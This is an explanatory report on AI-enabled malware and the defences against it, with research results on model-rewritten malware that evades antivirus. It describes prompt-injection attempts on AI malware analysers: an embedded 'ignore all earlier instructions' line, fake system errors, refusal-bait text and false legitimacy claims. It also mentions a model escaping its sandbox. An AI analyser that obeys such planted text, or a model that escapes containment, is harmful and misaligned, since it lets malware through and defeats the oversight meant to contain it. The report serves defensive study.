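A language model can rewrite malware without relying on a fixed list of changes, because it can work out what a piece of code does and write different code that does the same job. The model is usually not part of the malware. An attacker can run it on their own computer and send every victim a different version, so analysts see only the rewritten code, not the model. Malware that rewrites itself on the victim's machine, as PROMPTFLUX was meant to, needs access to a model during the attack, which makes it easier to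 notice and stop.

A well-made mutation engine preserves what a program does, but models make mistakes, so a version rewritten by a model may fail to run or lose a function. A test of rewritten malware therefore has to check both whether the new version still works and whether detectors miss it.

### Tests on rewritten malware

In an early test published in December 2024, the security company Palo Alto Networks had a language model repeatedly rewrite malicious JavaScript, the programming language of interactive web pages. The rewriting changed the output of the company's own classifier from malicious to harmless 88% of the time. Retraining the classifier on the rewritten scripts improved its detection of real malicious scripts by about 10%.

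*LLMalMorph* (2025) describes a test on Windows malware. The researchers had an open-weight model rewrite parts of ten known programs, which produced 618 variants. They submitted these to VirusTotal, a website that checks each file with more than 60 antivirus engines. About 73% of the variants set off fewer engines than the original had. These are the average results for six of the ten programs:

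| Malware | Engines that flagged the original | Engines that flagged the variants | Harder-to-detect variants that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exeinfector | 72% | 41% | 75% |
| RansomWar | 66% | 50% | 56% |
| HiddenVNC | 77% | 65% | 75% |
| Dexter | 83% | 72% | 67% |
| Fungus | 74% | 63% | 31% |
| Conti | 65% | 64% | 20% |

Even for Exeinfector, the simplest program, four in ten antivirus engines still recognised the average variant. For Conti, a ransomware program, the average detection rate hardly changed, and most of the variants that were harder to detect no longer worked properly. A person also had to repair code that would not compile. This took less than 14 hours for all 618 variants, or little more than a minute each, so it would barely slow an attacker down.

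Rewriting a single function can reduce the number of antivirus engines that detect a malicious script. In *SecRL-Prune* (2026), compressed open-weight models rewrote one function in each of three malicious scripts. Before the rewrite, 28 of 63 engines flagged one of these, a Python script. Afterward, 12 flagged one model's version and 9 flagged another's. The files were small, so one function could make up much of the code.

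Scanners do worse still on malware that AI writes from scratch, which has no known original to resemble. Most of the samples in *MalGEN* (2025) set off at most five of more than 75 antivirus engines. The result shows that a small model can now produce new malware, which used to take a programmer's time. It doesn't show that models write stealthier malware than people do, because a new program by a human author would be unfamiliar too.

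Classifiers that analyze a program's structure are also less accurate on rewritten malware. In *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring*, Tran, Dahle and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that use a map of which functions in an Android app call which others. The classifiers' accuracy fell by more than 60% in some cases on malware that a language model had rewritten. These classifiers sort malware into families, so an error does not always mean that they would have failed to detect the malware.

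Tran and colleagues then used a language model to produce altered examples for training, which improved robustness by up to 10% but recovered only a small part of the loss. The gains were also modest on real malware that differed from the training data. Training on examples with individual functions rewritten raised one classifier's accuracy on such malware from 57.8% to 61.0%, compared with about 95% on familiar kinds.

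### Judging behaviour instead of code

When malware rewrites itself, its code looks different but the attacker's goal stays the same. A program that steals passwords still has to read them and send them somewhere, so an antivirus product that monitors behaviour can catch any version of it.

Rewritten malware that gets past a file scan may still be stopped when it runs. In AV-Comparatives' March 2026 test, antivirus products missed some malware when scanning files but stopped most of that malware when it ran. Counts of how many VirusTotal engines detect a file leave out most of this protection, because those engines mainly scan the file.

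However, the samples in that test were ordinary malware. In *Mutate to Bypass*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build samples to get past seven commercial security products. The agents succeeded against every product, with success rates peaking at 90% against Windows Defender. A sample counted as successful if it ran without the product blocking it or raising a serious alert, so a product might still have caught what an attacker did next, such as encrypting files.

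Actions that look innocent on one machine may look suspicious across many. An administrator may log in to a server at night, but the same account logging in to thirty machines within an hour needs an explanation. Endpoint detection products therefore send records from every machine to a central service for comparison. A company that uses these products has to store the records and pay people to investigate the alerts, and its employees lose some privacy because the records show much of what they do.

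### Signs of an AI-driven worm

The Toronto worm did not try to hide, but Guan and colleagues warn that a later worm could use its administrator rights to delete logs or make its traffic look normal. The signs of running a language model should be harder to remove.

A worm that carries its own model has to store a large file, since even a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor usually takes up many gigabytes. A new file of that size is unusual on most office machines. An attacker can disguise the file, but shrinking it a lot would make the model less capable.

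Running the model also puts a heavy load on a graphics processor. If only 50 of a company's 10,000 machines can run such a model, its security staff can learn how those 50 are normally used. Attackers can limit the load, as the ShadowRay criminals did, but a worm that uses less computing power also attacks more slowly.

Infected machines without a processor that can run a model have to send requests to one elsewhere. A security camera that starts exchanging messages with a designer's workstation is suspicious even if encryption hides the content. Requests to a commercial model service also stand out on a machine that has no reason to make them, but this sign is becoming less reliable because more ordinary programs now use the same services.

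Failed attacks may be just as revealing. The Toronto worm failed more often than it succeeded, and failed attempts can leave records of rejected logins, error messages and crashed programs on a machine. As models improve, their attacks will fail less often and leave fewer of these traces.

Guan and colleagues did not test any detector. Signs of a running model would be least useful at AI companies, where large model files and busy graphics processors are normal, and in homes, where nobody monitors for them. In an ordinary office, these signs should be quite informative, especially when several appear together.

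### AI that analyses suspicious files

Someone still has to decide whether an unfamiliar program is malicious, and new programs arrive faster than analysts can examine them. The most thorough method is reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program was built and what it does. In August 2025 Microsoft announced Project Ire, a prototype AI agent that reverse engineers programs by itself.

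Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes an agent that first identifies a file's type and the parts that deserve attention. It then reconstructs the order in which the program's instructions can run and examines the important functions one by one, using the tools a human analyst would use. The agent records the evidence for each finding, and another tool checks the claims in its report against that evidence before it gives a verdict. In one case, this check caught an unsupported claim about a function's purpose.

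A malware detector's precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and its recall is the share of all malware that it finds. On a public collection of Windows drivers (programs that let the operating system control hardware), Project Ire had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83.

The harder test used nearly 4,000 files that none of the company's other automated tools could classify. Precision was 0.89 but recall was only 0.26, and 4% of the harmless files were wrongly flagged. These figures imply that a little over half of the files were malicious, and that Project Ire found roughly 600 of them, missed more than 1,600 and raised about 70 false alarms. Finding about a quarter of the malicious files that the other tools could not classify is a real gain, but it left most of the work to people.

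The result also depends on the earlier tools having removed the easy files. In a collection of a million files with 100 malicious ones, the same rates would give 26 correct alarms and about 40,000 false ones. Project Ire is therefore better suited to examining files already under suspicion than to scanning everything on a computer. Microsoft's undated project page, *Project Ire*, says the system will become part of Defender under the name Binary Analyzer.

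Newer models have done well on an easier task. In *MARS*, Choi (2026) gave six language models a summary of each of 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, about half of them malicious. The models flagged 77% to 99% of the Windows malware and 59% to 95% of the Linux malware. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most Windows malware but also wrongly flagged 18.5% of the harmless Windows programs. Qwen3.5-397B found 96.7% of the Windows malware and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the harmless programs.

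These scores are less impressive than they look, because a simple classifier given only five facts about each file, including its size and the type of processor it was made for, did about as well. Most of the 32-bit Windows programs in the collection were malicious and most of the 64-bit ones were harmless, so a detector could score well without analyzing any code. Choi therefore also compared results on the 300 files the simple classifier was least certain about. The classifier got 71% right and the models got 84% to 94%, so the models were evidently using more than those five facts.

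Analysts also want to know why a model reached its verdict. In another version of the test, each model listed the suspicious features it found, and a fixed formula turned the list into a verdict. Analysts can inspect and change such a formula, but accuracy was 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points lower than when the models gave a verdict directly.

### Text meant to mislead the AI analyst

An AI analyst reads text that an attacker may have written, so it is exposed to prompt injection. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the first documented attempt, which was crude. An unfinished malware program, which its author apparently named Skynet, contained an instruction to ignore all earlier instructions and report that there was no malware. The instruction failed against both OpenAI models the researchers tried, o3 and GPT-4.1.

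A year later, attackers were also trying to make the analysis stop. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes Mac malware that contained 38 fake system messages about problems such as a full disk or an expired login. The company links the malware to North Korea with high confidence. The messages were meant to convince an AI analyst that its own session was failing, but SentinelLABS presents no evidence that this worked. About a month after someone uploaded the file to VirusTotal, none of the conventional scanning engines there detected it. Apple's built-in protection recognised it, but only by a rule that matches that exact file.

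Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, reports on spyware that opens with text about nuclear and biological weapons, apparently so that an AI model will refuse to read further. Conventional scanning and behaviour rules still work on this spyware. A refusal need not help the attacker if the antivirus product responds by examining the file more closely instead of passing it.

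A false but plausible description of a malicious program can mislead an AI model more effectively than a direct instruction. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added text to malicious Windows programs that presented them as legitimate software. Gemini 2.5 Pro had classified 35 of the original programs as malicious, but it classified 30 of those as harmless after the text was added. A direct instruction to the model changed none of the 35 verdicts to harmless.

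GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did not call any of the 35 altered programs harmless, but they rated 71% and 43% of them, respectively, below "malicious", usually as "suspicious". Some of these lower ratings may not be due to the added text, because the researchers selected the 35 programs using only Gemini's original verdicts. Lower ratings still matter because analysts with a long queue look at files marked "malicious" first.

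In a repeat of the test, telling Gemini to distrust claims inside the file cut its wrong verdicts from 29 to 15. Choi and colleagues conclude that ordinary software should check such claims before the model sees them. If a file claims to come from a well-known company, for example, the software can check whether it carries that company's digital signature and pass the result to the model.

### Responding without waiting for a person

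In the 1990s, IBM researchers designed a "digital immune system" meant to cure infections automatically and distribute each cure faster than the virus could spread. When a program on a customer's computer looked infected, IBM's software sent a copy to a central laboratory. Machines there ran the copy in isolation, alongside decoy programs that any virus in it could infect.

The system compared the infected decoys to find the parts of the virus that stayed the same. It chose a signature from these parts that was unlikely to occur in harmless programs, and worked out how to repair an infected file. It tested the cure, then sent it to the affected customer and later to others. This took minutes, while an analyst might need hours or days. The antivirus company Symantec later brought the system to market.

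If copies of self-rewriting malware share no distinctive code, the system cannot extract a signature by comparing them. But the rest of the design is still useful, because a central service can study one victim's infection and send other customers a behaviour rule or the address of the attacker's server instead of a byte pattern.

Some products also respond to attacks automatically. When Microsoft's Defender for businesses detects several signs of an attack in progress, it can make other machines on the network refuse connections from a compromised one and suspend a compromised user account. Staff can reverse both measures. The AI agent that broke into Amazon's decoy finished within minutes, so a response that waits an hour for an employee could easily come too late.

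Antivirus software can do harm by acting on a false alarm. In April 2010, an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to mistake a core Windows file for a virus. After the software removed the file, many Windows XP computers lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly. Attackers might also cause a false alarm on purpose by making an important server look infected, so that the victim's own software cuts it off.

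Antivirus products should require more evidence for measures that do more harm when they are wrong. Disconnecting one office laptop for an hour does little harm, so a product can do it on moderate suspicion. Disconnecting a hospital's main server may endanger patients, and deleting a system file may leave a machine unable to start.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to its customers' machines. Part of its Falcon product runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. When an ordinary program fails, Windows can close it and keep running, but a failure in the kernel usually stops the whole machine.

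The new rules referred to 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it read memory it should not have used, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's program for checking rules before release had an error that let the faulty ones through.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines but about 40 times as many as WannaCry is known to have hit. Many machines crashed every time they started, before they could download a correction, so someone had to start each one in recovery mode and delete the faulty file. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment, although the update did not encrypt or steal anything.

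Customers could already choose to delay new versions of the Falcon program, but CrowdStrike sent detection rules to everyone at once to counter new attacks quickly. The company had treated the rules as data and so tested them less thoroughly than new versions of the program, even though a faulty rule could also crash a machine.

### Testing, staged release and access to the kernel

After the outage, CrowdStrike changed Falcon to check how many pieces of information it had before reading them, and the company expanded its tests of new rules. It also began releasing rules in stages and gave customers more control over when to receive them.

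Staged release limits the damage from errors that tests miss. If CrowdStrike had first sent the July update to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The crashes would have been obvious well within the hour.

The delay leaves other customers unprotected for longer, but how much this matters depends on how fast the attack spreads. A few hours would make little difference against the Toronto worm, which needed days to spread. Slammer spread so fast that even an immediate update would have come too late. The delay would matter most against something like Mirai, which spread over several hours. A maker can shorten the stages in such an emergency, but it then has less time to notice a mistake.

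Microsoft also began to require its security partners to release updates gradually and watch for problems. It developed a recovery feature that downloads repairs to Windows machines that cannot start, so that nobody has to fix them in person.

The larger change is to move security products out of the kernel. Apple began doing this on Macs in 2019, and in June 2025 Microsoft announced that it would let selected partners test a way to do the same on Windows. A faulty update could then stop the security product without stopping the whole machine.

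Security companies have run their products in the kernel because the products can see more there, start earlier, and are harder for an intruder with administrator rights to switch off. Outside the kernel, the products would need Windows to give them the same information and protect them from being shut down. The companies would then depend more on Microsoft, which sells a competing product.

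## How would software and networks have to be built and run?

A worm dies out if each infected machine infects, on average, fewer than one other before someone cleans or disconnects it. This can happen even if many machines are still vulnerable. Owners can block the worm's path to vulnerable machines, cut off infected machines sooner, or reduce the number of vulnerable machines, for example by patching them. Attackers now often have an exploit before most owners have installed the patch, so the other two measures matter more than they used to.

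### When an outbreak dies out

Suppose an infected machine infects another every two days and its owner cleans it after five days. It infects 2.5 others in that time, and each of those infects 2.5 more, so one machine leads to about six infections in the second generation and nearly 100 in the fifth. If the owner isolates the machine after one day, it infects only 0.5 others, so 100 infected machines lead to 50 more, then 25, and the outbreak ends after about 200 infections in total.

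Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, or R:

R = new infections per machine per day × days until cleaning or isolation.

The growth equation for scanning worms leaves out cleaning, so it predicts that every worm grows until it runs out of targets. With cleaning added, a worm grows only while R is above one. R also falls as fewer uninfected machines remain, but only late in an outbreak. If R starts at 2.5 and nothing else changes, about 89% of the vulnerable machines catch the worm at some point, even if every owner closes the hole while cleaning the machine. If owners remove the worm but leave the hole open, machines get reinfected, and the outbreak settles with about 60% of them infected at any time. Guan and colleagues warn that surviving copies of the Toronto worm could reinfect cleaned machines in this way.

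In the example, each of three modest measures would leave the outbreak growing, but together they would end it:

| Measure | R |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| Owners fix a third of the vulnerable machines | 1.7 |
| Barriers in the network block half of the attacks | 1.25 |
| Owners isolate infected machines after three days instead of five | 1.5 |
| All three | 0.5 |

The last figure assumes that the measures work independently. In practice, unpatched machines are often also unmonitored, and a worm could keep spreading among them.

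The faster a worm spreads, the less detection can achieve. Early in the Slammer outbreak, each copy of the worm found about seven new victims a minute, so owners would have had to disconnect every infected machine within nine seconds to get R below one. Only measures already in place could have stopped it. The AI-driven worms tested so far take hours or days to infect a machine, which gives staff time to respond. Security products that isolate machines automatically can respond sooner.

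### Patching in time

If patching were the only defense, owners would have to fix 60% of the vulnerable machines to bring R from 2.5 down to one. Patching slowed the Code Red worm from 1.8 new infections an hour per infected server to 0.7, after owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers. But a patch protects a machine only if the owner installs it before the worm arrives.

Google's security researchers estimate that the average time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The average is negative because attackers exploit some flaws before a patch exists. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* concludes that this is now routine.

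The average alone doesn't show that most flaws are exploited so early. If attackers exploited nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the average would also be minus 7 days. The average also covers only exploited flaws, and attackers never use most flaws.

Other figures suggest that owners have less time to respond. Rapid7, which sells security services, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before, in its *Threat Landscape Report 2026*. The median time from a flaw's publication to its entry in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to 5.

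Meanwhile, owners have become slower to patch. The telecoms company Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with the flaws in CISA's catalogue. The median time to patch one fully rose from 32 days to 43, CyberScoop reported, and the share they fixed completely fell from 38% to 26%. The median organisation also had about 50% more of these flaws to fix than a year earlier, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*.

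Even these figures may be too favourable. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) explains that the security company Qualys contributed more than a billion patching records. Organisations that pay a company to track their security flaws probably patch faster than those that don't.

As a rough calculation, suppose that owners patch a constant share of the remaining vulnerable machines each day and have fixed half of them after 43 days. If a worm appeared four days after the patch, only about 6% of machines would be patched, and R would fall from 2.5 to 2.3. The campaign against PaperCut's customers appeared four days after the disclosure. Bringing R down to one would require patching 60% of the machines, which would take 57 days. To reach 60% within four days, owners would have to patch half of the machines in three days.

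A language model can help attackers turn a patch or a security notice into a working exploit within a day, as the PaperCut case showed. That work used to take a skilled person days or weeks.

It is less clear how much AI has contributed to the figures so far. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) cites Verizon's report as evidence that AI has cut the time attackers need from months to hours. But CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers blame the growing backlog of patches more than AI, though they expect new models to make the problem worse. The history supports the researchers, since most of the fall from 63 days came before 2025, back when few attackers had models that could write a reliable exploit.

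No organisation can patch everything in three days, so it has to start with the machines that strangers can reach from the internet, then patch those that would give an intruder control of many others. If a patch is not ready or might break something important, the owner can switch off the flawed feature or block access to it for a few days. Automatic updates patch the rest faster than people can, but they occasionally spread a bad update, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage.

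A patch also does less to slow an AI-driven worm, because the worm can exploit other weaknesses. Suppose each infected machine infects 2.5 others on average (R = 2.5), and owners then fix one flaw on 60% of the vulnerable machines. If half of the patched machines have another weakness that the worm can use, the number of machines open to attack falls by only 30%, and R falls to 1.75 instead of 1.

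### Finding and repairing flaws automatically

Owners can only install patches that someone has written. DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether AI systems could find and repair software flaws without human help. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked on real open-source programs, written in C and Java, in which DARPA had planted flaws. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted.

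The finalists agreed to publish their systems. One of the systems, FuzzingBrain, later searched widely used open-source software and found 62 new flaws in 26 projects, including the printing system CUPS. The projects' maintainers have confirmed 43 of the flaws and patched 36.

Larger searches have run into a shortage of people. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, the model it first gave only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, examine 281 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the results as of 22 May 2026:

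| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 |

Outsiders checked some of the model's findings, and 91% were real flaws. If that rate held for the rest, they would include about 19,000 more real flaws, although the firms may have checked the most convincing findings first. Maintainers had fixed only 6% of the flaws reported to them, but many of the reports were only weeks old at the time, so this figure has probably risen.

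Many maintainers are volunteers, and they now receive reports of flaws from many sources at once. In November Anthropic (2026) noted that maintainers were receiving more reports than before. The Center for Internet Security describes flaw-reporting programmes that have closed because of the backlog, including the one for cURL, a file-transfer tool that many other programs use.

A longer list of known flaws can even make things worse for a while, because an attacker with a similar model can find the same flaws. The systems in the contest wrote repairs as well as reports, which helps because a maintainer can check a proposed repair and a test that demonstrates the flaw much faster than a bare description. Somebody still has to make sure the repair doesn't break anything else, and then every owner has to install it, which is the only step that lowers R.

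Automated searches also find some kinds of flaws more easily than others. The usual method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watches for crashes. It misses logic flaws, like the one behind the zero-day that Google believes criminals found with AI, because they don't cause crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to look for such flaws, and the simplest worked best. If that holds up, neither defenders nor attackers need elaborate tools to start looking.

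### Languages that rule out memory errors

Programmers can prevent memory errors, an important class of flaws, altogether. A program keeps its data in memory, in blocks of a certain size. The older languages C and C++ don't stop a program from writing past the end of a block if the programmer forgot to check the length of an input. An attacker can then send an input that is too long, overwrite whatever comes next and sometimes take over the program. Other memory errors occur when a program uses a block after giving it up.

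The Morris worm, Code Red, Slammer and EternalBlue all used memory errors. These errors suit worms because they can let an attacker run code on a machine without a password or any action by the user, which is most of what makes an exploit elite.

In a memory-safe language, the programmer can't make these mistakes by accident. Java and Python check every access while the program runs. Rust checks most of the rules before the program runs, which makes it fast enough to replace C in operating systems. Rust programmers can switch off some checks, but only in marked sections, so reviewers know where to look for mistakes.

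Google's Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones, provides the best evidence that writing new code in memory-safe languages works. Google began doing this around 2019, when memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. Their share fell to 24% by 2024 and was below 20% in 2025. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common.

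Google did this without rewriting most of its old code. Most memory flaws come from new code, and people gradually find and remove the ones in old code, so the total falls once new code is safe. In November 2025 Google reported finding one memory flaw in about five million lines of Rust, which it caught before release. It estimated that its C and C++ code had about 1,000 such flaws per million lines. That difference of several thousand times is too large to be explained by the Rust code being newer and researchers having had less time to search it.

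Old code is still a problem, because AI tools can now search it thoroughly for flaws. Runtime Verification, a company that checks software mathematically, chose as an example a piece of Linux code that reads descriptions sent by webcams. The code had one memory flaw in 2008 and another in 2024, and attackers used the second to unlock phones. The company set out to have language models rewrite the code in Rust, check that the new version behaved like the old one, and prove that this kind of error could not occur. Such work could make it affordable to replace the riskiest old code first.

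Memory safety would not stop every worm. Log4Shell was a flaw in a Java program, and React2Shell affected software written in JavaScript. Both languages are memory-safe, but the flaws were in what the code was written to do. The Toronto worm could also use default passwords, which work whatever programming language the software is written in.

### Proofs about programs

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program works on every possible input, whereas testing shows only that it works on the inputs someone tried. The proof requires a precise statement of what the program must do, called a specification, and a mathematical model of the machine the program runs on. A program called a proof checker then confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier steps.

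Such proofs used to be rare because they took experts years. The proof for seL4, a small operating system core, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

The libraries already had fuzzing programs, which pass inputs to particular functions and watch for crashes. The researchers used these tests to define what Claude had to prove, which was that no input under 64 megabytes could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude proved this for 239 of the fuzzing programs within a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

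A proof attempt fails where the program has a flaw, so the work also turned up hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions a memory flaw in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read structured text. Claude wrote fixes for the bugs, and some of the proofs apply only to the repaired versions, so people who run the old versions don't benefit until they update.

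OpenNET puts the length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts it at a billion. Either is too long for anyone to read, but Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that nobody has to, because the proof checker is a small program that rejects any invalid proof. A model that writes nonsense has to try again. A flaw in the checker could still let a false proof through, and Keles notes that researchers now check for this when a model has written the proof.

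The larger gaps are in what the researchers chose to prove. A program can pass a test for crashes and still be insecure, as a login program that accepted every password would be. The proofs cover the functions that the fuzzing programs call, not whole libraries. They assume that a program does one task at a time, though much real software runs several at once. They don't cover code that a program loads while running, or faulty hardware. The model describes RISC-V, a type of processor that few servers or office computers use.

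Two later projects closed some of these gaps. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about a complete Linux program on x86, which is harder to model and is the processor type in most servers and PCs. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, describe proofs of the core cryptographic protections in the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. That is a much stronger property than not crashing. But EconoTimes (2026), in *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, points out that the proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one messages, not all of Signal's code library.

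Keles wants people to name the property they proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Even seL4, which experts reviewed for years, had bugs outside what its proof covered. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that projects in which a model writes everything are very good at finding bugs, but that someone still has to check that a model-written specification describes what the program should do.

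These limits matter less against worms than they may seem to, because a worm usually has to get in through code that reads input from strangers, and this code is often small enough to specify and prove correct. If the programs that open images, unpack files and answer network requests could not have memory errors, attackers would lose many of their best routes, though they could still use those that don't depend on faulty code.

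### Stolen passwords and careless settings

An intruder with a valid password does not need a flaw in the software. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that intruders got in through software flaws in 31% of the incidents Verizon analysed and with stolen passwords in 13%. This was the first time in the history of Verizon's report that stolen passwords had not ranked first. But these figures cover only how intruders first get in. Once inside a network, NotPetya also used stolen passwords to move between machines, which let it reach patched ones.

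The Toronto worm succeeded in 52% of its attempts on machines with published software flaws and 55% on those with more general weaknesses, such as default passwords and wrong settings. Some of these general weaknesses were errors in website code, which a programmer could fix. Each copy of the worm shared any password it found with all the others, so one poorly secured machine could expose several well-maintained ones.

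Least privilege, the practice of giving each person and program only the access it needs, lowers R directly. Companies once commonly set the same administrator password on every office computer, so a worm that stole it from one machine could enter all the rest. If each computer has its own password, a stolen one opens only that computer. Administrators should also avoid using their most powerful accounts to read email or fix an ordinary laptop, because malware on the machine could steal the login and use it to enter others.

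Better login methods make passwords less useful to thieves. With a passkey, for example, a phone or computer proves that it holds a secret without sending the secret, so a fake website can't collect it. But after a login, a website usually gives the user's browser a token that keeps the session open, and thieves can steal the token instead, as the criminals linked to ShinyHunters did. Stolen tokens are less useful if they expire soon or work only on the device that received them.

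Programs also log in to each other without a person approving each login. Owners often give the accounts used for this broad access and forget about them. Listing these accounts and removing access that nobody has used for months would help. An AI agent could do much of this work, and Guan and colleagues propose a similar use for their worm, adapting it to find and repair weaknesses in its owner's network.

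### Dividing the network

Network segmentation splits a network into parts and allows only necessary traffic between them. In a hospital, a scanner may need to send images to one server, but it doesn't need to connect to the payroll computers. If the network blocks that connection, a worm on the scanner can't attack the payroll computers, even if they all have an unpatched flaw. Segmentation also protects old medical equipment that nobody can patch.

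How much segmentation lowers R depends on how the worm picks targets. If a worm tries random addresses across a company with 20 equal segments, barriers stop 19 of every 20 attempts, and R falls by 95%. A worm that looks for nearby machines first, as Code Red II did, spreads as fast as before inside its segment until it runs out of machines there. Whether the outbreak grows then depends on how many other segments each infected segment infects. Suppose that all 50 machines in a segment catch the worm, and each has a 1% chance of passing it to another segment before someone isolates the machine. The segment infects 0.5 others on average, so the outbreak dies out. If the chance is 4%, the segment infects two others on average, and the outbreak grows.

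Segmentation could also have cut most of the worm's copies off from their model on the Toronto test network, which had no such barriers, because only five of the 33 machines represented machines with graphics processors. If a company let only a few users connect to its graphics servers and blocked unexpected outbound connections, copies on ordinary machines would have no way to choose an attack.

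The main difficulty is knowing which connections are necessary. If staff block too much, programs stop working, so staff add exceptions, and over the years the exceptions can undo the barriers. Some systems, such as those for backups and updates, have to reach every segment. An intruder who controls one of them can bypass the barriers, so these systems need the best protection. Espionage groups also attack routers and other devices at the edge of a network, because companies can rarely run endpoint detection on them, as Google Cloud notes.

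### Household devices and the law

Few of these measures reach the devices in people's homes, which hardly anyone monitors or updates. In eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto study, gave the example of a laptop in a basement. No human attacker would have spent time on it, but an AI-driven worm can use it as a base for attacking better targets.

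Zhou and Freeman estimated that a worm's infections of household devices would double every few days. If they doubled every three days, each infected device would infect another about every 4.3 days. To make the outbreak shrink, someone would have to clean or disconnect infected devices within 4.3 days on average, but most owners would take months or never notice.

Internet providers are better placed to act because they can see unusual traffic from a customer's device and block it. The fall in Mirai infections at Telefónica Colombia suggests this can work well. But a slow worm that sends little traffic is harder to notice than Mirai was, and providers have little reason to pay for the work if most of the victims are elsewhere.

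The lasting remedy is for manufacturers to sell safer devices, and governments have begun to require them. Since April 2024, British law has banned default passwords that are the same on every device or easy to guess. Manufacturers must also state how long they will supply security updates, but they can choose the period.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers almost every product with software that can connect to another device or a network, from toys to firewalls. Products must not go on sale with known exploitable flaws and must have secure default settings. Makers must normally supply security updates for at least five years, and where possible the products must install them automatically unless the user opts out. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

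The act became law in December 2024, but it takes effect in stages. Under its timetable, the duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting began on 11 September 2026, and makers must send a first warning within 24 hours. The main requirements for new products apply only from 11 December 2027. A camera or television box sold before then can stay in use for years without meeting them.

Enforcement will be hardest for the cheapest devices. The off-brand television boxes in the Kimwolf botnet often come from little-known makers and are sold through online marketplaces. The act also puts duties on importers and sellers, so authorities can pursue them when they can't reach the maker. It can't help if a buyer orders directly from abroad and nobody checks the parcel. Even so, a worm needs R above one across all the devices it can reach to keep spreading. A law that makes most new devices harder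 to infect lowers R, which helps everyone, including people who own insecure devices.

### Controls that malware cannot switch off

All these barriers fail if the malware can remove them. A worm with administrator rights on a machine can turn off the firewall, delete the logs and stop the security software. After seeing the Toronto worm get around such controls, Guan and colleagues adopted the general rule that whatever enforces containment must run where the contained software cannot reach it.

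They applied the rule in four layers. The first blocked all traffic from the test network's virtual machines except what the researchers had allowed. The second imitated the internet, so the worm could download software, but only from copies stored in advance. The third stopped the laboratory's own servers from passing anything on, and the fourth kept the worm from starting outside the test network. Another program constantly checked these barriers and restored any that had changed.

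Ordinary networks are also safer when a restriction doesn't depend on the machine or program it restricts. Network equipment can isolate an infected laptop more reliably than the laptop can isolate itself. Backups survive ransomware if the machines they protect don't have permission to delete them. An AI agent that must not send email should have no working email login, because a prompt injection may cause it to ignore a written rule.

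Papernot wants AI developers to apply this to their own models by first testing them without an internet connection. He also calls for an international body to set standards for containing models. He wants reporting of security incidents to be compulsory, because outside researchers currently learn only what the developers choose to publish.

The outer barrier is also software and may have flaws, like those Claude Mythos Preview used to escape its sandbox. This is a good reason to use several independent layers and to keep the code that enforces them small enough to prove correct.

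## How much damage could AI-enabled malware do, and does AI favour attackers?

A single worm could plausibly do about $100 billion of damage, roughly ten times as much as NotPetya. AI makes such an attack more likely because it can help more people write the exploits a worm needs. AI also helps defenders find flaws, but a flaw stays open until someone writes a patch and owners install it. AI therefore probably favours attackers in the first months after a new ability appears and may favour defenders later.

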